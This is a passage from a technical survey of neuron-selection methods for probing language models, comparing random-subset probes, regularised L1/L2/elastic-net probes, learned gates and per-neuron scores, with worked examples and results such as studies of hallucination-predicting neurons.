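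Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe is the special case of this framework in which *q* always draws the full set. The entropy is then zero, and the first term of the bound is the ordinary log-likelihood. Stańczak and colleagues used this probe in the same way as their own, setting neurons to zero at test time and measuring the log-likelihood, rather than ranking neurons by the probe's weights.

A probe trained only on all 768 neurons can fail badly when given just 10 of them. Suppose the neurons together add 6 to the log-odds of past tense for an average word, and an intercept of −6 balances them. Ten typical neurons would add only about 0.08, so the probe would give nearly every verb a 99.7% probability of being in the present tense. The individual weights are also wrong for small subsets.

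Neurons A, B and C from the greedy selection example, where B only cancels A's noise, show both the benefit and a drawback of random subsets. The table compares three linear models fit to labels of +1 or −1 by minimizing squared error. The second is trained on random subsets that include each neuron independently with probability 1/2.

| Neurons | *R*², refitted to each subset | *R*², trained on random subsets | *R*², trained on all three |
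|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | −2.44 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.56 | 0.52 | −2.44 |
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| A, B and C | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The model trained on all three neurons has an *R*² below zero on A alone, which means that it does worse than always predicting the average. Training on random subsets fixes this by making the model give A a weight that also works when B is missing. But this compromise prevents the model from using the difference between A and B, so it scores the pair A and C above the pair A and B, even though A and B are far better. A more thorough search would not help, because testing every pair with this model would still return the wrong one. If *q* drew A and B together more often than fair coins do, the model's weights would move towards the right combination, which is one reason to let training adjust the sampling weights.

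### Results on 29 properties

Stańczak and colleagues ran these probes through the same random-subset test as the Gaussian probe, on all 29 combinations of language and property. The table gives the average NMI, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Neurons | Conditional Poisson | Poisson | Linear, trained on all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 (66%) | −0.18 (62%) | −0.28 (51%) |
| 50 | 0.18 (73%) | 0.03 (70%) | −0.18 (59%) |
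| 100 | 0.31 (78%) | 0.22 (77%) | −0.06 (65%) |
| 250 | 0.54 (86%) | 0.53 (86%) | 0.24 (77%) |
| 500 | 0.69 (92%) | 0.69 (92%) | 0.59 (88%) |
| 768 | 0.71 (93%) | 0.71 (94%) | 0.78 (95%) |

The conditional Poisson probe had a higher NMI than the linear probe in 98 to 100% of the comparisons at every subset size from 10 to 500 neurons, and the Poisson probe did in 95 to 100%. The results of the two sampling schemes differ most at 10 neurons and are almost identical from 250 on, as expected if the difference comes from the subset sizes used in training.

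With all 768 neurons, the ordinary linear probe scores 0.78 and the probe trained on random subsets scores 0.71. The linear probe trained only on the full set, while the other probe trained on subsets of uniformly drawn sizes, which include the full set about once in 768 draws. An ordinary probe is therefore the better choice for measuring how much information the whole layer carries.

The conditional Poisson probe had higher NMI than the Gaussian probe in 50% of comparisons at 10 neurons, 70% at 100, 99% at 250 and all of them at 500. The Poisson probe had higher NMI than the Gaussian probe in only 21% of comparisons at 10 neurons. The Gaussian probe was more accurate than both at every size up to 250, although its poor calibration lowers its NMI. The better choice at small sizes therefore depends on whether the researcher needs correct labels or reliable probabilities.

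Random subsets test only scoring, so Stańczak and colleagues also ran greedy search with each probe. The ranking was similar. The Gaussian probe slightly led the conditional Poisson probe for the first few neurons but fell far behind later, and the conditional Poisson probe slightly beat the Poisson probe for up to 20 neurons. Each probe scored the neurons it had selected itself, so a higher score could mean better neurons or just a better classifier for the same neurons.

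### Hidden layers and random masks

The training method works for any probe that gradient ascent can train, including probes with hidden layers. Adding one hidden layer raised the conditional Poisson probe's average NMI from 0.04 to 0.06 at 10 neurons and from 0.21 to 0.26 at 50. A second layer added at most 0.01.

Part of the gain may come from patterns in the activations that a linear probe cannot use. A hidden layer also helps with parameter sharing. Real activations are almost never exactly zero, so the zeros indicate which neurons are missing, and a network with hidden layers can weight the remaining ones accordingly. For example, it could give neuron A a small weight when neuron B is zero and a large one otherwise.

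Researchers in feature attribution, who measure how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, have developed this idea further. They need predictions from many subsets of the inputs, and training a separate model for each subset would take too long. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) instead train a single network, EVAL-X, hiding each input with probability one half. They prove that the best possible network of this kind gives the true probability of the label for every subset, because it can use the pattern of hidden inputs to apply a different function to each subset. *FW-Shapley* (2025) adds that the distribution of the masks does not affect this optimum. A linear probe has to use the same weights for every subset, so the sampling scheme determines which subsets those weights favour.

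Jethani and colleagues also checked how close a real network comes to the ideal. They created three datasets with 11 inputs each and trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. They then used both EVAL-X and the separate networks to evaluate the inputs that four selection methods had chosen, measuring AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC from EVAL-X was lower every time, by 0.001 to 0.027. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the methods compare the same way under both evaluations. This is nearly right, but on the first dataset EVAL-X put the method L2X just ahead of INVASE (0.742 to 0.740), while the separate networks put INVASE ahead (0.767 to 0.759). Sharing parameters can therefore reverse a close comparison, even for a flexible network with only 11 inputs.

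Image models show the same weakness as the zeroed linear probe. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches from images that a vision transformer divides into 196 squares. Without further training, the network's predictions stayed close to the original ones while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. Training with random masks gave the best results at every level of removal. They made each mask by drawing the number of patches uniformly and then choosing that many at random, which is conditional Poisson sampling with equal weights.

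Some of these methods also mark missing inputs more clearly than a zero would. *FastSHAP* (2021) replaces them with a value that never occurs in the data. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), one network learns to distinguish real zeros from those created by masking. Giving a linear probe the mask as an extra input would add a separate intercept for each neuron. That would correct the shift caused by masking neurons with a nonzero average, but A would still have the same weight whether or not B is included.

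The masks must not depend on the example. L2X, which trains its selector and classifier together, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier then identified the digit with 96% accuracy. The selector had in effect classified the image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. EVAL-X, which was trained with random masks, reached only 11.4% accuracy on the same pixels, close to chance for ten digits. The latent-variable probe avoids this problem because *q* is the same for every word, so the choice of neurons cannot carry information about a particular word's tense.

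### Comparing many languages

A probe that trains in minutes makes much larger studies possible. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* applied the Poisson version to 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, another multilingual model. For each combination, the researchers used greedy search to select 50 neurons, then counted how many the languages shared.

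On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 neurons (20%) for the same category. Two random selections of 50 from 768 neurons would share about 3. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, the overlap for grammatical number was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs in multilingual BERT, 51% in the smaller XLM-R and 74% in the larger one. For mood, the figures were 0%, 7% and 5%. Closely related languages shared more neurons, as did languages with more text in the training data.

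This result is more positive than that of Antverg and Belinkov, who rarely found consistent overlap using the Gaussian probe. The difference is smaller than it seems, because no category in multilingual BERT had significant overlap in more than 40% of pairs. The study also selected neurons by their log-likelihood on the test words, which would inflate a reported accuracy but matters less for a count of shared neurons.

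Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, used the same probe to track the overlap at 18 checkpoints from the training of three sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual language model. Greedy search with retraining would have taken about 50,000 fits for each language and property at every checkpoint, even in the smallest model. They compared the overlap with how well each model, after training on an English task, performed the same task in other languages. Across language pairs, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.72.

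In the two smaller models, the overlap almost vanished at one late checkpoint, and performance in other languages fell to roughly chance. English performance declined too, so these checkpoints may be damaged and could account for part of the correlation. The largest model had no such collapse, and its correlations were still 0.57 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.53 for labelling parts of speech.

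## Regularised probes: choosing neurons by their weights

A linear probe trained on all 768 neurons has a weight for each one. The simplest way to select neurons with it is to keep the *k* with the largest absolute weights, which takes one training run and no search. Researchers usually train the probe with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and the kind of penalty affects which neurons rank highest.

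### L1, L2 and elastic net

With a penalty, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\log p_\theta\!\left(\pi^{(n)}\mid h^{(n)}\right) + \lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, the second is the L1 penalty, and the third is the L2 penalty. Setting λ<sub>2</sub> to zero gives the lasso, and setting λ<sub>1</sub> to zero gives ridge regularisation. Using both penalties gives the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*.

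Only the L1 term makes weights exactly zero. For a single weight θ with the loss ½(θ − *a*)², the best value without a penalty is *a*. An L1 penalty with λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 moves a weight of 0.5 to 0.4, and a weight of 0.05 to 0. An L2 penalty with λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 halves both, to 0.25 and 0.025. The L1 penalty's pull towards zero is equally strong for weights of every size, whereas the L2 penalty's pull weakens as the weight shrinks.

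In a probe with an L1 penalty, a neuron's weight stays at zero if

$$\left|\sum_n e_n h_j^{(n)}\right| \le \lambda_1$$

where *e*<sub>n</sub> is the probe's error on word *n*, the true label minus the predicted probability. Orthogonal matching pursuit uses nearly the same quantity to choose its next neuron. The difference is that an L1 probe adjusts all its weights together, so it can find pairs that a greedy search misses. The table gives the weights of linear models on the neurons A, B and C from the greedy selection example, where B is useful only for cancelling A's noise. The models minimise half the average squared error plus the L1 penalty.

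| λ<sub>1</sub> | A | B | C | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | −0.92 | 0.04 | A and B |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | −0.62 | 0.12 | A and B |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.27 | C and A |

The two largest weights belong to the best pair when the penalty is weak, but to C and A when it is strong, which is the same mistake that greedy selection makes. Cancelling A's noise takes two large weights of opposite sign, and a strong penalty on those weights outweighs the benefit.

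### Two nearly identical neurons

If two neurons are exact copies, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Suppose the sum has to be 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have an L1 penalty of 2λ<sub>1</sub>, so L1 favours neither. Their L2 penalties are 4λ<sub>2</sub> and 2λ<sub>2</sub>, so L2 favours an equal split.

Real neurons are never exact copies, and small differences between them break the L1 tie. Suppose the network has a copy of C with a little extra noise (variance 0.01). The table shows the weights from two training samples that differ only in the copy's covariance with the label, which is 1% higher in the second. With 100 training words, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

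| Penalty | Sample 1: C | Sample 1: copy | Sample 2: C | Sample 2: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| L1 (λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.1) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| L2 (λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.05) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Elastic net (both) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With L1, all the weight moves from C to the copy. Both probes would predict equally well, but a researcher who looked only at the selected neurons would see no overlap.

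L2 is more stable, but it splits weight among redundant neurons. Ten copies of C would get about 0.05 each, and could all rank below a much less informative neuron that has no copies. The elastic net is a compromise between L1 and L2. Zou and Hastie describe a "grouping effect", in which strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together. They recommend the method particularly for data with many more variables than examples.

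### Linguistic correlation analysis

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used an elastic net to rank neurons in a translation model and a language model, a method they call linguistic correlation analysis. Both models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Their paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019.

A task such as part-of-speech tagging has dozens of labels, and the probe has a separate weight for every combination of neuron and label. To turn these weights into a single ranking, the researchers:

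1. Sort the neurons for each label by absolute weight.
2. Take the top neurons for each label until they account for 1% of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Pool these neurons across labels and put them at the head of the ranking.
4. Raise the percentage in small steps to 100%, adding the new neurons each time.

Suppose four neurons have absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for nouns, and 1, 1, 2 and 6 for verbs. To cover 50% of the total weight for each class, the first neuron is enough for nouns and the fourth for verbs, so these two come first. Covering 80% adds the second neuron for nouns and the third for verbs.

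NeuroX's implementation of the method orders the neurons within each batch arbitrarily. With 40 labels, the first batch can contain 40 neurons, so the "top 10" may be an arbitrary choice among them. The code also averages the loss over words, whereas the published formula sums it. This makes a given λ stronger in the code by a factor equal to the number of words in a training batch. For the L2 term, the code uses the square root of the sum of squares, which further changes the meaning of λ<sub>2</sub>.

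Dalvi and colleagues tried 81 combinations of λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> on English parts of speech. Accuracy was 94.0% without a penalty and 93.4% with both set to 10<sup>−5</sup>, the value they chose for each. Accuracy was much more sensitive to the L1 penalty. Raising λ<sub>1</sub> alone to 0.01 reduced it to 47.7%, while the same value of λ<sub>2</sub> left it at 91.3%.

They then checked the rankings by keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. In one test, they set all other activations to zero and used the original probe. In the other, they trained a new probe on the kept neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

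| Network and task | All neurons | Top 10%, original probe | Bottom 10%, original probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German parts of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

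The large gaps with the original probe are weak evidence for the ranking. Neurons with tiny weights contribute little to that probe's output, so it will do badly with only those neurons, whatever information they carry. New probes are a fairer test. The top neurons still do better with them, but by only 8.5 percentage points for English parts of speech in the translation model. A simple baseline that gives each English word its most common part of speech, without using any neurons, is 91.6% accurate, which is better than the new probe on the top 10% of neurons.

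The number of neurons needed to reach 25% of the weight varied by label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, while the end of a sentence took fewer than 10 and the names of months only a couple. L2 regularisation spreads weight over redundant neurons, so it could account for some of the apparent spread.

Dalvi and colleagues also set neurons to zero inside the translation model. Removing the top neurons for parts of speech or semantic tags made translations worse, but removing the top neurons in a different ranking harmed them more. That ranking uses no labels and favours neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models. Removing its top 50 of about 2,000 neurons lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. The neurons with the largest probe weights are therefore not always the ones the network depends on most.

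Choosing the penalties by hand proved cumbersome and error-prone, according to Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They automated the choice by maximising

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

where *A*<sub>t</sub> and *A*<sub>b</sub> are the probe's accuracies with only the top or only the bottom 20% of neurons, *A*<sub>z</sub> is the accuracy of a probe without a penalty, and *A*<sub>l</sub> is the accuracy with the penalty. A penalty that widens the gap between top and bottom by five points scores better even if it costs four points of accuracy. The score thus rewards concentrated weights, which a strong penalty can produce even when the information is spread out.

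They applied the method to 9,984 neurons from all layers of BERT, adding 1% of the neurons at a time and retraining until the probe was nearly as accurate as one using every neuron. About 400 neurons were enough for parts of speech (95.9% accuracy, against 96.0% with all neurons) and for semantic tags. Dividing sentences into phrases took 1,000, and CCG supertagging, a more detailed grammatical labelling, took 1,500.

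### Scale and correlation

The size of a weight depends on the units of the activation. Suppose neuron C and a second neuron provide equally good, independent evidence about tense, but the second neuron's activations are ten times smaller. A linear model without a penalty gives the second neuron a weight of 3.33 and C a weight of 0.33, so the second neuron looks ten times as important. With an L1 penalty of 0.1, the second neuron's weight is zero, because it would need a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty grows with the size of the weight. The same neuron can therefore rank first or be dropped for reasons unrelated to tense.

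The researcher can fix this by standardising, which means subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training words. The two neurons then get equal weights, 0.47 without a penalty and 0.40 with one. If there is no penalty, it is enough to multiply the finished weights by the standard deviations. A penalty affects which weights survive training, so the researcher has to standardise beforehand. Standardising can also magnify a neuron that barely varies, even if most of its variation is noise.

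Standardising does not solve the problem of correlated neurons. C and its near-copy already have almost the same standard deviation, and L1 still gives one of them all the weight. A large standardised weight also does not mean the neuron is indispensable, since a new probe could use the copy instead.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared the three penalties on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. In BERT, the top neurons from L1 and the elastic net overlapped by up to 64%, while those from L2 overlapped with any other method's by at most 29%. They also scored each method by how well its neurons matched a ranking pooled from several methods. For L1 and the elastic net, this score fell from about 0.54 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.39 in its last. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, L2 scored higher than both. Fan and colleagues hypothesise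 that this pattern arises because neurons in the last layers are highly correlated.

Agreement between methods is a doubtful measure of quality, because similar methods can make the same mistakes. L2 picked unusual neurons, yet its selection gave the highest accuracy when the researchers trained new probes on 30 selected neurons from BERT, at 95% compared with 93% for L1.

### Adaptive thresholding

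Ranking by weight has a further weakness, which is that the weights come from a probe on all the neurons, while the researcher wants the best small subset. Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed, updates the weights as the set shrinks:

1. Train an elastic-net probe on all the candidate neurons.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights and drop the rest.
3. Train a new probe on the neurons that remain.
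4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *k* neurons are left.

Retraining the probe between cuts helps when neurons are redundant. Suppose ten copies of an informative neuron have weights of 0.05 each, and five weaker neurons have weights of 0.1. A single cut to the top five would discard all ten copies and lose the best signal. If the researcher drops only five neurons, five copies survive, and their weights rise to about 0.1 when the probe is retrained. As more copies are dropped, the weights of the remaining ones keep growing, so at least one is likely to reach the final set.

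The table compares the number of training runs needed to select 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, including the final probe.

| Method | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Rank once by weight | 2 |
| Adaptive thresholding, halving the set each time | 5 |
| Adaptive thresholding, dropping one neuron at a time | 719 |
| Greedy selection with retraining | 37,175 |

The halving schedule trains probes on 768, 384, 192, 96 and 50 neurons. These probes are larger than most of those in a greedy search, but training them still takes about 630 times less arithmetic in total for the same number of passes through the data. Even searching over 81 penalties at every stage would take only about 400 runs. The schedule also gives a subset at each of these sizes, although a researcher who wants every size from 1 to 50 needs smaller steps near the end.

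Unlike greedy forward selection, adaptive thresholding starts with both A and B, so it can keep them as a pair. But Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in average activation between the two classes. Like other methods that score neurons individually, this step could discard B before the first probe is trained.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend adaptive thresholding for studies that cover a wide range of *k* and can use some extra computation. Their timed comparison includes L1 ranking but not adaptive thresholding, so it doesn't show how much the repeated training improves the result.

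### Learned gates

Another approach is to give each neuron a gate that multiplies its activation by a number between 0 and 1, and to learn which gates to close. The penalty then applies to the number of open gates instead of the size of the weights, so it doesn't favour neurons with large activations.

A gate that is only ever open or closed has no gradient, which is why the latent-variable probe needed the score-function method. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a softer random gate. For gate *i*, they draw *U*<sub>i</sub> uniformly between 0 and 1, take its log-odds *L*<sub>i</sub> = ln *U*<sub>i</sub> − ln(1 − *U*<sub>i</sub>), and compute

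$$S_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+L_i)/\beta}},\qquad Z_i=\min\!\left(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,S_i-0.1)\right)$$

*S*<sub>i</sub> always lies between 0 and 1 and increases with θ<sub>i</sub>. Stretching *S*<sub>i</sub> and then cutting it off at 0 and 1 often leaves the gate *Z*<sub>i</sub> fully closed or fully open. With β = 2/3 and θ<sub>i</sub> = 0, the gate is closed in 17% of draws, open in 17% and partly open in the rest. With θ<sub>i</sub> = 3, it is fully open in 80% of draws and closed in only 1%. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ<sub>i</sub> because the partly open gates change smoothly with it. The penalty is the average probability that a gate is not closed. Cao and colleagues keep the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training and then raise it gradually.

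Subnetwork probing searches for a part of BERT that can perform a task with a simple classifier on top. It puts the gates on weights inside BERT, so closing one changes the network's computation as well as the probe's input. With one gate per neuron in each weight matrix, the method scored 93.4% on identifying parts of speech, compared with 90.3% for a probe with a hidden layer on the unaltered BERT. For grammatical relations between words, the scores were 86.9 and 76.7. Even 72 gates, one for each large weight matrix, were enough for high accuracy on both tasks.

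Cao and colleagues conclude that their subnetwork probe is also less able to learn a task by itself, since it did worse on randomly initialised networks. That result holds for two of the three tasks when every layer is random, including the word embeddings. But when they kept BERT's embeddings and randomised the rest, the subnetwork probe did slightly better than the other probe on two tasks.

Later work adapts the gates to other purposes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) leaves out the classifier and looks for the parts that reproduce the model's own output. It can also replace a closed component's activation with one from a corrupted input instead of zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) rounds every gate to 0 or 1 after training. Rounding is needed to get a definite subset, but it can change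 the predictions if many gates are still partly open.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In the best-known recent use of L1 selection, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025, *H-Neurons*) searched the MLP layers of six language models for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers.

They asked each model questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output. This ratio reflects the neuron's effect rather than its raw activation, but it doesn't have the same variance for all neurons, so an L1 penalty can still favour some over others. They averaged the ratio separately over the words of the answer and over the rest of the response. The probe had to distinguish the answer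 words of false responses from everything else, which discourages it from using neurons that are active in answers whether they are true or false.

The researchers used the same L1 penalty and chose its strength by a grid search, maximising the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. They then kept only neurons with positive weights, whose activity predicts a hallucination. Since the search favours sets that do little damage when switched off, the finding that a model still works without these neurons is partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

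The table gives the number of selected neurons per 100,000 and the probe's accuracy in percent. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist.

| Model | Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 86.6 |
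| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 | 67.2 | 74.3 | 96.7 |

On TriviaQA, these probes were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes on equally many random neurons. They generally beat the random-neuron probes on the other datasets too, except that Llama 3.1 8B's probe scored 43.1% on nonexistent things, below its random-neuron probe. Because the probes were trained only on TriviaQA, their performance on the other datasets suggests that the neurons reflect something more general than trivia.

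Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it.

### Are they the hallucination neurons?

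A small set of neurons can predict hallucinations even if other sets can too. Cavus and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used a procedure similar to the original study's, but fixed the penalty, labelled whole responses and kept all neurons with nonzero weights. For Gemma, this selected 9 of 348,160 neurons on TriviaQA, 8 on BioASQ and 4 on NQ-Open. The original study had selected about 35.

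Detection still worked, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open (chance is 0.5). MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three. Cavus and colleagues write that their improvements over the baseline exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two are not comparable, because theirs are AUROC minus 0.5 and the original ones are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

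They then applied five diagnostics, D1 to D5, to test whether the selection was unique and stable. The first three concern a single dataset. For TriviaQA, they used a separate run that selected 10 neurons.

| Diagnostic (Gemma 3 4B) | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | more than 30% |
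| D2: average overlap between selections from resampled training data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| D3: L1 neurons that are also among the top neurons with an L2 penalty | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 | below 50% |

The overlap in D2 is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. A value of 0.47 corresponds to two sets of ten that share six or seven neurons. All three datasets fail all three diagnostics. We would expect this if L1 were choosing representatives from groups of correlated neurons, as with C and its copy.

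D2 is the most direct evidence, since it shows that the list changes when the training data changes slightly. D1 is harder to interpret without a figure for typical neurons, because among 348,160 candidates, many neurons chosen at random might also have a close partner. Low overlap in D3 is unsurprising, because an L2 penalty spreads the weight over so many neurons that small differences determine which ten come first. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

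D4 tests whether the neurons affect the model's answers. Switching off the selected neurons in Gemma reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. For MedGemma on BioASQ, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the selected neurons off, but was 50.4% with random neurons off. Both drops from switching off the selected neurons were statistically significant relative to the original model, but they were not tested against the random control. The results support a small effect of the group as a whole, but don't show whether any individual neuron has an effect.

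D5 compares the neurons selected for different datasets and models. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than the 0.0002 expected by chance. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three neurons selected in Gemma on TriviaQA were also selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four that TriviaQA and BioASQ shared in Gemma, which makes it a good candidate for further tests.

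The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons. A probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, and one trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.65 on NQ-Open, even though the two selections had no neurons in common. Hallucination must therefore be predictable from different sets of neurons. But when the BioASQ probe kept its original decision threshold, its balanced accuracy on NQ-Open, which gives both classes equal weight, was 50%, no better than guessing.

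Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter version of D4 that they have not yet run. The control would switch off unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, instead of random neurons. If this had the same effect as switching off the selected neurons, there would be little reason to single out the neurons selected with L1.

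## Scoring each neuron separately

Scoring neurons one at a time takes even less computation than training an L1 probe on all of them together. The researcher computes each neuron's score directly from its activations and the labels, keeps the *k* highest-scoring neurons, and trains a single probe on them.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the mean difference, the gap between a neuron's average activation on positive and on negative examples. If past-tense verbs are the positive examples, neuron *j* scores

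$$s_j=\left|\bar h_j^{\,\text{past}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{present}}\right|$$

Antverg and Belinkov extended this to properties with more than two labels. Their ranking, Probeless, adds up the gaps between the averages for every pair of labels *z* and *z′*:

$$r_j=\sum_{z,z'}\left|\bar h_j^{\,z}-\bar h_j^{\,z'}\right|$$

With two labels, this ranks neurons exactly as the mean difference does. With three labels, the gaps add up to twice the difference between the highest and lowest averages if each pair counts once, so the middle average has no effect. For example, averages of 0, 1 and 5 have gaps of 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 10. With ten labels, a neuron that separates five labels from the other five has a gap in 25 pairs, while a neuron that singles out one label has a gap in only 9, so it needs a gap almost three times as large to get the same score.

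The F-statistic also accounts for how much a neuron varies among words with the same label. It divides the variance between labels by the variance within them. For two labels with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> words,

$$F_j=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\left(\bar h_j^{\,1}-\bar h_j^{\,2}\right)^2}{s_j^2}$$

where *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> is the pooled variance within the labels. The first factor is the same for every neuron, so the F-statistic ranks neurons by their mean difference measured in standard deviations.

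The fourth score is *I*(*Y*; *h*<sub>j</sub>), the mutual information between the label and a single neuron's activation. Activations are continuous, so Gurnee and colleagues estimate it with a nearest-neighbour method. Roughly, it checks whether words with similar activations tend to have the same label.

The table shows scores for four invented neurons on four past-tense and four present-tense verbs. The mutual information values are for a large sample with the same pattern.

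| Neuron | Past-tense activations | Present-tense activations | Mean difference, Probeless | F-statistic | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 20, 20, 20, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 150 | 1 |
| 4 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean difference ranks neuron 2 first only because its activations are large. The F-statistic ranks neuron 3 first, which separates the tenses perfectly. Mutual information ranks neuron 4 as high as neuron 3, but no single threshold separates −1 and 1 from 0, so a linear probe could not make full use of neuron 4.

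For the 17,488 English training words and BERT's 768 neurons, the mean difference and Probeless each take about 13 million additions. The F-statistic also needs about 13 million squaring operations. Mutual information takes longer, since sorting the activations for all the neurons alone requires roughly 190 million comparisons, but it still takes far less computation than greedy selection with retraining.

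### Copies and partners

Scoring each neuron separately ignores what the other neurons contribute. Near-copies of a good neuron therefore all rank at the top. Neuron B from the greedy selection example ranks near the bottom because its only use is to cancel A's noise.

Gurnee and colleagues' results are consistent with the problem with near-copies. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. With one neuron, selection by mean difference averaged 0.832 and L1 selection averaged 0.818. With eight neurons, L1 selection did better, averaging 0.906 compared with 0.890. The comparison understates any benefit from neurons like B, because the initial filter by mean difference could already have removed them.

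Separate scores are more stable, because a neuron's score doesn't depend on which of its copies the method has already chosen. Antverg and Belinkov found that the top 100 Probeless neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. But some of this overlap may occur because neurons with large activations tend to have large raw differences for any property in any language.

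### Scale and class imbalance

Standardising each neuron first removes the effect of scale, as it does for L1 probes. For two labels, the mean difference then ranks neurons in the same order as the F-statistic. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) takes this approach, then trains an L1 probe on the 16 to 256 highest-scoring units to rank them again.

Standardising in the other direction, across units, doesn't help. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares one group of texts with two others and standardises each of the two sets of differences this way. This subtracts the same number from every difference in a set and divides by the same number, so the order of the units within each set stays the same. It only puts the two sets on the same scale before averaging them.

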